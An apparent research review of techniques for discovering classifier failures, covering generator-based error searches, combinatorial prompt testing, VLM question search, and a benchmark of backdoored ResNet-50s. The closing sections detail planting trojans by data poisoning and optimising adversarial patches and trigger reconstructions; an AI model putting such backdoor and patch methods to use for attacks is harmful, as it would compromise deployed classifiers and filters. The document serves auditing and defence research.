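To justify the learning agent, Taparia and colleagues turned off the generator's updates and compared the agent with simpler strategies that sometimes chose the word that seemed best and otherwise chose one at random. The agent spread its choices more evenly over the 20 words, with an entropy of 2.80 against 2.40 for the best alternative.

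Picking words evenly isn't much of an argument for learning, because picking entirely at random would spread the choices most evenly. The agent's exploration rate of 0.95 also favours an even spread. A more relevant comparison is with training the generator on every seed word in turn for the same total time. For "stripes", this produced worse pictures than using the agent, which had learned to drop unpromising words, but this is one example, judged by eye.

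Meaningful seed words seem to matter. When the search started from strings of random characters, it took a very long time to produce anything meaningful and mostly generated arbitrary images.

### The case for TCAV as the judge

Taparia and colleagues also tried having people or a language model choose between the two groups. Eight computer science students gave live feedback, and the program used their average rating as the reward. In another run, GPT-4o rated from 0 to 1 how well each set of images explained the class through the given concept. The reported running time was 180 seconds with the students, 72 with GPT-4o and 56 with TCAV.

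The researchers' main argument is that students and GPT-4o can see the pictures and know that stripes go with zebras, but have no access to the classifier's activations. These judges would give the same ratings whether the network relied on stripes or on grass. The argument seems right, and would be even if people were faster. But it favours any measure taken from the network, including a simple average of the class's logit, which the researchers didn't compare.

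TCAV may also be a poor measure at some layers. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove that the score must be 0 or 1 when only a linear step separates the chosen layer from the logits. The gradient is then the class's weights wₖ, which are the same for every image, so the sensitivity wₖ · v is positive for all the images or for none.

Taparia and colleagues don't discuss this, but it appears to apply to three of the four ImageNet classifiers they tested. In InceptionV3, they measured activations in the last block, which is followed only by an averaging step and the final linear layer. In the two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, they used the logits, which are the output of the final linear layer.

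If each group gets a single concept vector, the preference update can't work at these layers. When both scores are 0, there is no reason to prefer either group, and when a score is 1, it exceeds 0.7, so the update doesn't run. Averaging over several vectors would allow intermediate scores, and the paper refers to average scores, so the updates may have worked better than this suggests. The GoogLeNet results, which make up most of the paper, avoid the problem because several nonlinear layers follow the layer used in that network.

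In one of the paper's checks, the researchers tested a "dots" concept five times in the last block of a ResNet-50, using TCAV's usual linear classifier. The scores averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.54, which is about what three scores of 1 and two of 0 would give. When they switched to logistic regression, a different way of fitting the boundary, the score was 0.00 every time. The switch made the score repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

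### Concepts unlike the class

Taparia and colleagues compared RLPO with three methods that take their concepts from photographs of the class. EAC cuts out segments with a segmentation model, while CRAFT and Lens break the photographs into recurring components. The table gives the average similarity between each method's concept images and photographs of the class, measured with CLIP and with a ResNet-50. Each range covers the three concepts reported for that method.

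| Method | TCAV score | Similarity (CLIP) | Similarity (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Lens | 1.0 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.42–0.50 |
| CRAFT | 1.0 | 0.72–0.76 | 0.44–0.57 |
| RLPO | 1.0 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.02–0.04 |

RLPO's images clearly look less like the class, so they avoid the patches of zebra that Taparia and colleagues object to. But low similarity is an advantage only if the concept influences the classifier, since a picture of a teapot would also look unlike a zebra. The only evidence of influence in this table is the TCAV score, which is 1.0 for every method. Because the score doesn't measure how large the influence is, RLPO's concepts could matter more than the retrieved ones, or much less.

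The comparison is also uneven because RLPO trained its generator to raise this score and the other methods didn't. A fairer check would score real photographs of each generated concept. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* that generated concept images may contain artefacts and often vary less than real ones.

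### Stripes, running and mud

For "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the three highest-scoring concepts came from the seed words "stripes", "running" and "mud", in that order. The pictures for "running" show trees, so the seed word describes that concept poorly. The researchers located the concepts in photographs of zebras with CLIPSeg, a model that highlights the parts of one image that resemble another. The "stripes" images matched the animal, the "running" images matched the background, and the "mud" images matched the grass and soil. CLIPSeg's heatmaps show where the photographs resemble the concept images, not how the classifier used those regions.

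The concepts were consistent across three runs. Pictures from the same seed word had a similarity of 0.99 to one another, while pictures from different seed words had similarities between 0.67 and 0.73.

The researchers used a deletion test to confirm the order of importance. They gradually removed the highlighted region from the photographs and measured the area under the resulting curve. The area was largest for "stripes" and smallest for "mud", which they take to confirm that stripes matter most. But according to the caption of a similar graph in the appendix, a lower area is better. That is the usual reading if the curve shows the classifier's confidence, because removing something important makes confidence fall quickly and leaves a small area underneath. The result would then suggest that "stripes" mattered least.

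However one reads the graph, there is another problem, which is that the region that matches "stripes" is the whole zebra. Removing it also removes the legs, mane and outline, so a drop in confidence wouldn't show that the stripes were responsible.

### What people recognised

RLPO is meant to find concepts that people wouldn't think of. To test this, Taparia and colleagues showed people a picture of a class and two concepts with similar TCAV scores, one from RLPO and one from a retrieval method. Participants chose one, both or neither as a possible explanation of the network's decision. The results table lists 260 laypeople and 240 experts, but the survey had 50 participants who each saw ten pictures, so these are probably numbers of answers, from 26 laypeople and 24 computer science graduates familiar with explainability.

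| Share of answers that missed the concept | Laypeople | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved concept | 6.54% | 10.45% |
| Generated concept | 91.54% | 65.45% |

Taparia and colleagues conclude that RLPO finds concepts the network has learned but people can't imagine. The survey figures would fit equally well if the generated concepts had nothing to do with the classifier's decision, because people would reject those concepts too, and the survey would count each rejection as a concept they had missed. Only the TCAV score separates the two cases, and RLPO optimised that score. The survey needed a third option at each question, showing a generated concept with no influence on the network. If people had rejected those pictures just as often, their answers would not have been evidence about what people can imagine.

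The instructions also told participants that there was no single correct answer, so it is odd to score their answers for accuracy. People may have chosen a patch of zebra simply because it looks like a zebra.

In a separate study, 19 machine-learning engineers saw the three zebra concepts and chose those they thought GoogLeNet would use. All of them chose "stripes", some also chose "mud", and most missed "running". They then saw where each concept appeared in a photograph. Eighteen agreed that this helped them understand the network, and 16 agreed that it gave them new insights.

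Engineers can feel they understand a network better after an incorrect explanation, so their answers don't show whether the trees matter to GoogLeNet. The researchers could have asked the engineers to predict how the network would label new photographs, such as zebras against a bare wall, before and after seeing the concepts. They did not run such a test, but they did use RLPO's findings on "tiger" to retrain GoogLeNet.

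### A hair-colour classifier with a known bias

Taparia and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to tell blonde hair from other colours. Earlier work had shown that classifiers for this task tend to associate blonde hair with women. RLPO's images for the seed "female face" had a higher TCAV score for "blonde" than its images for "male face".

This confirms the bias but isn't quite a discovery, because the researchers adapted the seed words to include gender. The usual seven questions are about patterns, colours, textures and shapes, not who is in the picture, so an auditor who didn't already suspect a gender bias might have missed it.

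The seed "male face" gave a more interesting result: as the search trained the generator, it began to draw men with long blonde hair. The classifier is supposed to detect blonde hair, but long hair is a plausible spurious feature in photographs where most of the blonde people are women. The seed didn't mention hair length, so RLPO introduced a detail that a search over fixed words can't easily find. One would still have to check whether the classifier responds to length, for example by testing it on photographs of men with long dark hair and men with short blonde hair.

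### A theorem that assumes most of its conclusion

The paper also offers a theoretical argument for generating concepts. Let N be the set of concepts that the network has learned. Let H, R and G be the sets that people can propose, that retrieval methods can extract, and that a generator can produce. Theorem 1 states that

(number of concepts in both G and N) ≥ (number in both H and N)

and likewise with R in place of H. So a generator covers at least as many of the network's concepts as people or retrieval methods do.

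The proof assumes that G contains everything in H and everything in R, which leaves little to prove. If people can think of ten of the network's concepts, for example, then by assumption the generator can produce all ten, so it covers at least ten.

A sceptic would question this assumption, because Stable Diffusion can't draw everything people can name, as Augustin and colleagues found with the Clumber spaniel. It might have even more trouble with a patch cut from an X-ray. Taparia and colleagues list the generator's limited ability to render some concepts among the weaknesses of their method. The theorem also concerns everything a generator could produce, whereas an actual search explores the neighbourhood of 20 words for a limited time, so it could miss concepts that an engineer would have thought of at once.

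Another theorem in the paper has a similar weakness. It states that the reward rises as the search approaches the threshold, but its proof assumes that the TCAV score rises at every step, which is what the training is meant to achieve.

### How far RLPO gets from the dataset

The generated pictures are new, but the seed words come from photographs of the class. The program strengthens this dependence by ranking the words by how well they match the class's photographs on average. Even if BLIP mentioned the feeder in some hummingbird photographs, the program might drop "feeder" in favour of "green" or "feathers", which fit far more of them. Something that never appears in the class's photographs, such as the baseball that makes a classifier label a grey whale as a shark, has almost no way to enter the list.

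Training the generator can partly compensate, as the long-haired men show. Taparia and colleagues argue that the pictures can drift beyond the seed's original meaning, but they accept that seeds affect the search's direction and speed, and they recommend using more of them. They also note that the generator's training data may introduce biases, and that the search could produce non-medical pictures for a medical classifier if those activate it. They suggest combining the TCAV score with the preferences of experts in the field. That would keep the pictures relevant to doctors, but it might filter out the strange triggers that a security test is meant to find.

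The choice of test images is the more serious restriction for finding triggers. TCAV measures the effect of moving a zebra photograph's activations slightly towards a concept. It doesn't measure whether the classifier would label a picture of trees and stripes "zebra" if there were no zebra in it. A concept can raise the zebra logit in every photograph of a zebra and still be far too weak to change the label of an empty savanna. Running the generated pictures through the classifier and counting how many it labels "zebra" could test this directly. Taparia and colleagues report the classifier's labels for the "zoo" sequence, but they don't give an error rate for any concept.

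## Generating images from descriptions and counting the errors

Someone deciding whether to release a classifier needs to know how often it gives the wrong answer, which a TCAV score doesn't measure. In 2022, Wiles and colleagues at DeepMind estimated this by using an image generator to make many pictures of a known object and counting the ones the classifier mislabeled. They also searched for a description that made the errors more common. The method needs only black-box access to the classifier.

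### From a wrong label to a description

To test the class "fly", the program starts with the prompt "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)", which it builds from the class name and its parent category in WordNet, a database that organizes nouns by category. Imagen, a diffusion model from Google, then generates the images. Since the prompt names the object, nobody has to label the images by hand.

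The classifier then labels every picture. To leave out near misses, Wiles and colleagues count an error only if the classifier's three highest-ranked labels include neither the correct class nor another class from the same WordNet family. The program sorts the mislabelled pictures by the incorrect label they received and groups those that look alike.

Flamingo, a captioning model, describes these pictures in short sentences modeled on three captions that the researchers wrote by hand, which include the subject, its position and the background. The program starts each new caption with the original prompt, so the caption always names the fly. One caption adds that the fly is in focus on a yellow flower, with a blurred green background.

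Any of these details might be irrelevant, so Imagen draws a new set of pictures from the caption, and the classifier labels those too. The comparison is the one that defines a failure mode, applied here to a single wrong label t, with y again the true label and z the description:

P(classifier answers t | y and z) > P(classifier answers t | y)

The left side of the inequality is the error rate on images generated from the full description, and the right side is the error rate on images generated from the plain prompt. Even a tiny increase would satisfy the inequality, so the size of the increase also matters, and there must be enough errors to rule out chance.

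Finally, the program shortens the description. It tries each sentence alone with the plain prompt, keeps the most promising one, and tries dropping its adjectives. For the fly, this leaves "it is on a flower".

### Flies on flowers and crayfish in nets

Wiles and colleagues applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They chose three classes at random.

| True class, wrong label | Added description | Any error, plain prompt | Any error, with description | This wrong label, plain prompt | This wrong label, with description |
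|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat, snow leopard | The background is green | 0.11% | 0.64% | 0.00022% | 0.0032% |
| Fly, bee | It is on a flower | 0.48% | 4.11% | 0.0014% | 0.72% |
| Crayfish, chainlink fence | It is in a net | 0.93% | 6.31% | 0.00047% | 1.73% |

A flower makes the "bee" error about 500 times more common, and a net makes the "chainlink fence" error about 3,700 times more common. The flower is a spurious feature, since the fly is clearly the subject and a flower isn't a bee. But a net does look like a chainlink fence, and Wiles and colleagues suggest that the classifier fails to identify which of the two objects is the subject of the photograph.

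The researchers chose by hand which wrong labels to count, and this affects how to read the ratios. On plain pictures of Persian cats, 87.3% of the errors were "lynx", while "snow leopard" almost never came up. A very rare error can increase by a large factor more easily than a common one. The three descriptions raise the rate of all errors combined by factors of six to nine, which is a better guide to how much harder the pictures became to classify.

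The paper also lists 36 more pairs of true and wrong labels. For these, it counts any wrong top label outside the WordNet family as an error. The increases range from about twofold, for bees labelled "rock crab", to more than 2,000-fold, for flying robins labelled "hummingbird". Showing a jeep parked in the snow raised the rate of "snowplow" from 0.30% to 17.86%.

### The cost of twenty errors

At each stage, the search continued until it had found 20 pictures with the chosen wrong label. If a fraction p of the pictures have that label, finding 20 takes about 20 / p pictures on average. For flies labelled "bee", this gives

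plain prompt: 20 / 0.000014 ≈ 1.4 million pictures
with the flower: 20 / 0.0072 ≈ 2,800 pictures

At one picture per second, a graphics card would need 16 days for the first search and about 47 minutes for the second. The Persian cat required the most pictures, with 9.1 million plain ones and another 625,000 with a green background.

The program can't start with the search that needs fewer pictures, because it gets the flower from captions of mislabelled pictures, which it must first find with the plain prompt. Most of the pictures are needed because the search accepts only one rare wrong label. A search that accepted any error on flies would find 20 in about 4,200 pictures, but only about one error in 340 would be "bee", so it would probably miss the association with flowers. Someone who already suspects flowers can go straight to the comparison.

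Wiles and colleagues point out that the resources this method requires also hinder attackers, who could use it to find pictures that get past an automatic filter. A company can slow them down by limiting how many images each user may submit.

### Other generators, other classifiers and real photographs

An error might come from some quirk in how Imagen draws flowers. To check, the researchers made 30 pictures per prompt with DALL·E 2, a generator from OpenAI. The ResNet-50 labelled nine of the flies on flowers "bee" and none of the plain flies. For crayfish, the "chainlink fence" errors went from none to four. With Stable Diffusion, failures rose from one to two for the fly and from four to 16 for the crayfish.

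The direction of the error is the same each time, but the rate varies widely. The classifier labels a fly on a flower as a "bee" in 0.72% of Imagen's pictures and in 30% of DALL·E 2's. Because the rate depends on both the classifier and the generator, it can't be used to estimate how often the classifier would fail in use.

Another reason for caution is that the ResNet-50 misclassified 8% of flies in the real photographs of ImageNet's test set, but only 0.48% in Imagen's plain images. The researchers suggest that Imagen produces unusually typical, easy examples.

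Two vision transformers also made the fly error, but less often. In ViT-B/32, the flower raised the rate of "bee" from 0.0002% to about 0.023%, a factor of 114. In ViT-B/8, the rate rose from 0.0002% to 0.0027%, a factor of 13.5. All of these classifiers are several years old.

The researchers also generated pictures from captions of ImageNet-A, a set of real photographs that are hard for classifiers, and collected 12,332 that the ResNet-50 got wrong. A second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, failed on 78% of them. Three models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k failed on 39% to 53%. Some of these shared errors may come from pictures in which the generator drew the wrong object, which would make every classifier seem to fail.

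For the most important check, Wiles and colleagues took 30 real photographs from Google for each of four searches. The classifier labelled no flies "bee" in the results for "fly", but two in the results for "fly on flower". It labelled no crayfish "chainlink fence" until the search added a net, when it mislabelled four. The fly result is weak because, even if flowers had no effect, both errors would fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time.

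A larger test covered the 36 further pairs, using 100 images from Google for each description and five versions of ResNet-50. The average rate at which robins were labelled "hummingbird" rose from 1.1% to 10.3% when the bird was flying. The average rate at which lighthouses were labelled "submarine" rose from 0.4% to 2.7% when the lighthouse was on a small island at the horizon.

These were two of only six pairs that produced any errors of the predicted kind. For the other 30, the rate was zero with and without the description. The researchers suggest that 100 images were probably too few. That explains the absence of the rarer errors, but not of all of them. The classifier labeled 75% of the generated pictures of white envelopes with a red dot "ping-pong ball" and 42% of those of white, fluffy feather boas "Maltese dog". If those rates applied to real photographs, 100 images would have contained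 dozens of errors. Either the search engine returned pictures that didn't fit the descriptions, or these errors depend on how Imagen draws envelopes and boas.

### Descriptions that the search missed

When the researchers themselves added "it is walking in the snow" to the description of the Persian cat, the classifier labelled 0.016% of the images "snow leopard", a rate five times higher than with the green background, and the rate of all errors rose to 8.15%. The automatic search presumably missed this description because Imagen rarely puts a Persian cat in the snow unless the prompt mentions it, and the captioning model can describe only what appears in Imagen's images.

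The generator can also overrepresent rare things. By one estimate, about one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but the researchers found nine blue ones among 100 of Imagen's plain crayfish pictures. A search on these pictures could easily report a failure on blue crayfish that hardly anyone would encounter, while testing few pictures of more ordinary scenes.

Captions lose information too. One crayfish picture looks so much like a fence that a person can easily see what caused the error, but Flamingo's caption describes the crayfish's colour, antennae and position without mentioning what makes it resemble a fence. New pictures generated from that caption wouldn't repeat the error.

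### Testing combinations of attributes

One way to generate images of a rare condition, such as snow, is to name it in the prompt. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called PromptAttack that does this. Engineers first list the conditions that the classifier must handle, and PromptAttack then fills in a prompt template with a value for each attribute, such as viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. This produces combinations that a plain prompt almost never does. In a test with 100 combinations of car type, colour and setting, the rarest made up less than 0.01% of the images from a plain prompt, but every combination made up at least 0.5% when the prompts named them.

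The difficulty is the number of combinations. For minivans, five attributes gave 18,720 possible prompts. PromptAttack reduces this by combinatorial testing, which software engineers also use to test programs with many settings. Instead of trying every full combination, it makes sure that every combination of a few attributes occurs somewhere. A small invented example with three attributes shows how four prompts can cover every pair of values, although there are eight full combinations:

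| Prompt | Colour | Background | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orange | Snow | Rear |
| 2 | Orange | City | Front |
| 3 | White | Snow | Front |
| 4 | White | City | Rear |

Images generated from the first prompt would reveal an error that requires only an orange van and snow, but none of the prompts would reveal one that also requires a front view.

For the minivans, Metzen and colleagues used 1,230 prompts to cover every combination of three attribute values. They generated 16 images per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.5, or 19,680 in total, compared with almost 300,000 for the full set. They ranked the prompts by the median probability that a classifier assigned to a chosen wrong label, because a few badly generated images hardly affect a median.

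The strongest prompt for "snowplow" described a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures "snowplow", although changing only one of the attributes didn't mislead it. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and photographed in snow, and that a rear view would hide a plough, so the picture doesn't show that the minivan lacks one.

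The generated pictures might not have shown minivans at all. *FailureAtlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 247,000 kinds of request that the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, gets wrong. But ConvNeXt-B labelled only 1% of the same kind of picture "snowplow", which suggests that most did show a minivan. The researchers then found 16 matching real photographs in LAION-5B, and each classifier mislabelled between six and eight of them. ConvNeXt-B got six wrong, so the generated pictures had greatly understated its problem. However, 16 photographs chosen partly by hand can't show how common the error is.

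Generating only 16 pictures per prompt makes small effects harder to detect. An error that occurs in 0.72% of pictures, as with Imagen's pictures of flies on flowers, would be absent from all 16 about 89% of the time and would barely affect a median. PromptAttack is therefore suited to finding combinations that often fool a classifier. It also tests only attributes that someone has listed, so it would have found the link between snow and the Persian cat only if an engineer had included snow among the backgrounds.

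The same approach can expose failures that harm particular groups of people. Metzen and colleagues generated pictures of people who varied in age, gender, region and hair. A classifier trained on ImageNet-21k labelled up to 25% of the pictures of some groups, such as older African men with long hair, as "ape". An average over all the pictures of people would mostly hide this.

### Editing photographs from the test set

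*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) starts from real test images instead of generating new ones. A model captions a photograph, and a language model changes one phrase of the caption. It may change the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the type of picture, for example from a photograph to a sculpture. A filter discards edits that would change the class. Stable Diffusion then edits the photograph to match the new caption, keeping the rest as close to the original as possible.

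An edited photograph differs from its original mainly in one respect, so if the two receive different labels, the edit is probably the cause. With two unrelated pictures, the cause could be any of the differences between them. In one example, the ResNet-50 recognised a dog sled pulled by huskies but failed to recognise it when the edit turned the huskies into schnauzers. Prabhu and colleagues suspect that few training photographs showed schnauzers pulling a sled.

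On 15 ImageNet classes known to rely on context, the ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.86% on the original photographs to 74.01% on the edited ones. As a control, the researchers passed the photographs through the same process without changing the captions. Accuracy stayed at 79.86%, so the image processing alone didn't cause the drop.

That control doesn't cover edits that accidentally remove the object. Fifteen people looked at a sample of 50 edited images and found the original label still plausible for 95% of them. If the label was wrong for the other 5%, those images could account for most of the drop of about six points. The individual examples are therefore stronger evidence than the average. Anyone can inspect them, and the full set of about 780 edited images is small enough to check.

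### Searching with a person in charge

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) describes AdaVision, a tool that keeps a person in the loop because people can often tell at once whether a picture shows the right object and whether a failure matters. AdaVision retrieves real pictures from LAION-5B instead of generating them.

The user types a topic, such as "banana on kitchen countertop", and the tool fetches photographs whose CLIP encodings are close to that of the phrase. The user marks a few of the classifier's answers as right or wrong and sets aside photographs that don't fit the topic. For the next round, the tool mixes the phrase's encoding with those of up to three photographs, preferably ones the classifier got wrong, and fetches the photographs nearest to the mixture, so the results drift towards the classifier's failures. When a topic is exhausted,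 GPT-3 suggests new ones based on those that have produced many failures.

Forty people with some training in machine learning used the tool on several kinds of vision model. They found nearly twice as many failures as they did with a version that searched by the phrase alone. In a ViT-H/14 classifier, one of the best of its time, they found that kitchen countertops triggered "microwave" and witch hats triggered "cauldron" in pictures with no microwave or cauldron.

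Gao and colleagues checked whether the topics described real weaknesses by retrieving new photographs for each one. ViT-H/14 failed on 28.47% of them on average. It failed on at most 8.6% of the photographs for topics from Domino, which automatically groups a classifier's errors on the validation set and captions the groups. The baseline failure rate for a plain phrase such as "a photo of a banana" was 1.33%. Domino had few errors to group because it was limited to ImageNet's validation set, where a strong classifier makes few errors.

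This method takes roughly 20 minutes of human time per class, so 1,000 classes would take more than 300 hours. People also choose which topics to pursue, so they may never search for an association that seems absurd to them, such as the one DASH found between strings of beads and leopards.

### Learning which questions a model gets wrong

Systems that answer questions about images need a different kind of search, because the same photograph may be easy or hard depending on the question. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the photographs fixed and searches over questions. A questioner model writes questions about a photograph, the model under test answers them, and a verifier model judges both the questions and the answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the questioner more likely to write questions that receive a high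 reward.

The reward for a question is

reward = a × (novelty of meaning + novelty of wording) × V × (1 − C) − b × (1 − V)

where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a and b are constants. The novelty of meaning is 1 minus the question's similarity to the closest earlier question that the model got wrong on the same photograph. The novelty of wording is 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words.

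Suppose both constants are 1, the similarity is 0.7, and four stored questions begin with "How many". A valid new "How many" question earns 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 if the model answers it wrongly and 0 if correctly. An invalid question loses 1.

Adding the two novelty terms lowered the share of the questioner's valid questions that drew wrong answers from 66.70% to 47.58%, but made the questions much more varied. Without the terms, the questioner drew wrong answers mostly by repeating a few templates such as "How many". A search that maximises only the error rate can therefore keep finding the same weakness.

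The test used 1,000 photographs and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, as both questioner and answerer. The best method without reinforcement learning, which prompts a model to write follow-up questions based on earlier answers, had a failure rate of 39.89%. The trained questioner's questions tested 126 distinct skills, such as detecting damage or comparing parts, while those of the untrained questioner, the next best method on this measure, tested 109. These totals count skills tested, although the paper's conclusion calls them failures.

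Judging an answer to an open-ended question is harder than checking a class label. When Imagen draws a fly, the prompt supplies the correct label, and a program only has to compare it with the classifier's prediction. For an open-ended question, someone has to decide whether the question makes sense, whether the picture contains the answer, and whether the model's reply is right. For example, "What traffic light is located to the immediate left of the train?" has no good answer if the picture shows two such lights or none.

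Jain and colleagues therefore computed the final figures with a second judge, Gemini 3 Flash, so that the questioner couldn't gain just by exploiting mistakes made by the verifier used to train it. People agreed with Gemini on whether a question was valid 80% of the time, and on the answer 75% of the time. The 25% disagreement on answers is large given that the gap between the methods is under eight points.

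If the judge's mistakes were random, they would narrow the gap between the methods. For example, a judge that misjudged 25% of answers at random would turn true failure rates of 30% and 50% into 40% and 50%. A more serious problem is that the judge may make more mistakes on long, convoluted questions than on short ones, because training moves the questioner towards long, convoluted questions. Jain and colleagues report that their human study confirmed the higher failure rate.

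A skill with a high failure rate is also a less specific finding than a trigger. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters all failed on about 41% to 60% of questions about traffic signs. An engineer would know from this where to look, but not whether the cause is snow on the sign, a misleading background or small lettering. The failure rate also depends on which model asks the questions. Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest of the three, failed on 29.37% of the questions from a questioner with 3 billion parameters and on 38.97% of those from one with 7 billion.

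## Testing the search tools on networks with planted faults

An ordinary classifier doesn't come with a list of its triggers. When a search turns up flies on flowers, researchers can confirm the finding on new pictures, but they can't tell how many other failures the search missed. Two methods that report different triggers for the same class are also hard to compare. Many evaluations therefore rely on substitutes, such as a TCAV score or people's opinions of the pictures, and a method can do well on these without finding anything the classifier uses.

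When researchers plant a fault in a network, they know what a search tool should find. Such a fault, called a trojan or backdoor, makes a known trigger produce a known wrong output. Researchers usually plant it by data poisoning, which means adding the trigger to a few training images and changing their labels. The network still behaves normally on images without the trigger, so an ordinary test set won't reveal the fault. For their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues planted triggers that people can recognise, then measured how often people identified the right trigger from each tool's pictures.

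### Sixteen triggers in one network

The researchers took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, poisoned a small share of the training images, and trained the network for two more passes through the data. The benchmark uses 12 of the resulting trojans, and the network contains four more whose triggers the researchers kept secret for a later competition.

| Trigger | Type | Works on | Wrong label | Success rate |
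|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | Patch | Any image | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | Patch | Any image | Albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | Patch | Wallets | Orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | Patch | Red wolves | Goose | 92.0% |
| Jaguar | Style | Any image | Vizsla (a dog) | 98.1% |
| Elephant skin | Style | Any image | Ice cream | 100% |
| Jellybeans | Style | Piggy banks | Ruler | 96.0% |
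| Wood grain | Style | Ladles | Capuchin (a monkey) | 82.0% |
| Fork | Natural object | Any image | Cicada | 30.8% |
| Apple | Natural object | Any image | Bucket | 38.7% |
| Sandwich | Natural object | Any image | Cellphone | 37.2% |
| Donut | Natural object | Any image | Spoonbill | 42.8% |
| Spoon (secret) | Natural object | Any image | Lawn mower | 24.2% |
| Carrot (secret) | Natural object | Any image | Drum | 32.2% |
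| Chair (secret) | Natural object | Any image | Coho salmon | 17.6% |
| Potted plant (secret) | Natural object | Any image | Punching bag | 40.0% |

For a patch trojan, the researchers pasted a small picture at a random position in one in 3,000 images. They varied its colours, added noise and blurred its edges, because the network might otherwise have learned to respond to any sharp-edged square. For a style trojan, they used a program to repaint the whole image in the texture of another image, such as one of elephant skin.

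To plant the natural-object trojans, the researchers used a detector to find training photographs that already contained a fork, then relabelled about one photograph in 1,500 as "cicada" without editing the images. Of the three types, this is the closest to an accidental fault, since a network can learn to associate forks with food in much the same way.

Some trojans work only on images of one class. For every wallet image that the researchers marked with a green star and relabelled "orangutan", they also put a star on another image and left its label alone. These extra images teach the network to associate "orangutan" with the combination of star and wallet rather than with the star alone. The poisoning as a whole lowered the network's accuracy on clean images by 2.9 percentage points.

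### Searching for a patch that works anywhere

Several of the tools look for a patch that changes the label wherever someone pastes it. Write δ for the patch, x for a photograph, t for a random transformation such as resizing, and l for a random position. The search looks for

δ* = the patch δ that minimises the average over x, t and l of −log p(target class | x with δ added) + λR(δ)

where R penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. Because the search can't choose the photograph or the position, the patch has to work on most of them.

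Brown and colleagues introduced adversarial patches in 2017 and made them by changing the pixels directly. Such patches often consist of fine patterns with no recognisable object. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* describes a method that instead changes the numbers inside BigGAN, an image generator, so the patch tends to contain shapes that people can describe. One patch that made a ResNet-50 mislabel bees as "fly" showed coloured circles, which led the researchers to try a traffic light. When they pasted a picture of one into one photograph of a bee, the network went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% in "fly".

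That copy/paste step tests whether the description is right, since a synthetic patch may work because of a faint pattern that nobody notices. But the published examples are favourable. The researchers tried up to ten natural pictures for most attacks and showed the six photographs, out of 50, on which the target class gained the most confidence.

A patch search might also just draw the target class. The method can discourage this by adding penalties that favour patches that look realistic and that a classifier confidently assigns to some other class. Pasting in a real picture of the target class at the same small size gave the target an average confidence of only 0.24%. The synthetic patches did far better, and some still worked when printed. The researchers printed the best ten of 100 and photographed each beside nine household objects. The network's average confidence in the target class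 was 31%, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so the effect varied widely between photographs.

For the benchmark, Casper and colleagues added a version that trains the generator itself. The trained generator can quickly produce many different patches, whereas the original method optimises them one at a time.

### Reconstructing a trigger with TABOR

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, designed their search specifically to detect trojans. It looks for a mask M, which marks the pixels that the trigger covers, and a pattern Δ, which gives their colours:

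image with trigger = (1 − M) × image + M × Δ

For each class, the search adjusts M and Δ until clean images with the trigger added receive that class's label. But the search almost always finds a trigger, even in a network with no trojan. Guo and colleagues noticed that the false triggers tended to be scattered, very large, or placed over the object. Even when the search found the real trigger, it often returned a larger version.

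TABOR adds four penalties to the search for a trigger. The first limits the trigger's size and the second limits how scattered it is. In a row of four pixels, for example, the masks 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, 0, 1, 0 both cover two pixels, but the squared differences between neighbours add up to 1 for the first mask and 3 for the second. The third penalty applies when the network gives the wrong label to an image with the trigger area blanked out, and the fourth when it doesn't give the target label to the trigger alone. TABOR then scores the trigger it found for each class and looks for outliers.

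These assumptions suit the faults Guo and colleagues had in mind, which were simple shapes or symbols in the corner of an image, but they fit some of the benchmark's trojans poorly. A green star on its own shouldn't produce "orangutan", so the last penalty would push the search away from the right answer. Casper and colleagues reproduced TABOR's results on small triggers and adjusted its settings for the benchmark's larger ones. For style trojans, they used a mask that covers the whole image.

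### Finding natural pictures with SNAFUE

A person still had to look at the coloured circles and think of a traffic light. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated this step with SNAFUE (search for natural adversarial features using embeddings).

SNAFUE first optimises ten synthetic patches through the generator. It then passes these patches and about 250,000 natural pictures through the classifier and records the activations in the layer before the logits. It gives less weight to units that respond inconsistently to the synthetic patches. For example, a unit with an average activation of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 keeps 75% of its weight, while a unit whose standard deviation exceeds its average gets none.

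The program then picks the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of the patches. It leaves out any picture for which the target is among the classifier's ten highest-ranked classes. Finally, it pastes each remaining picture into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten pictures that raise confidence in the target the most.

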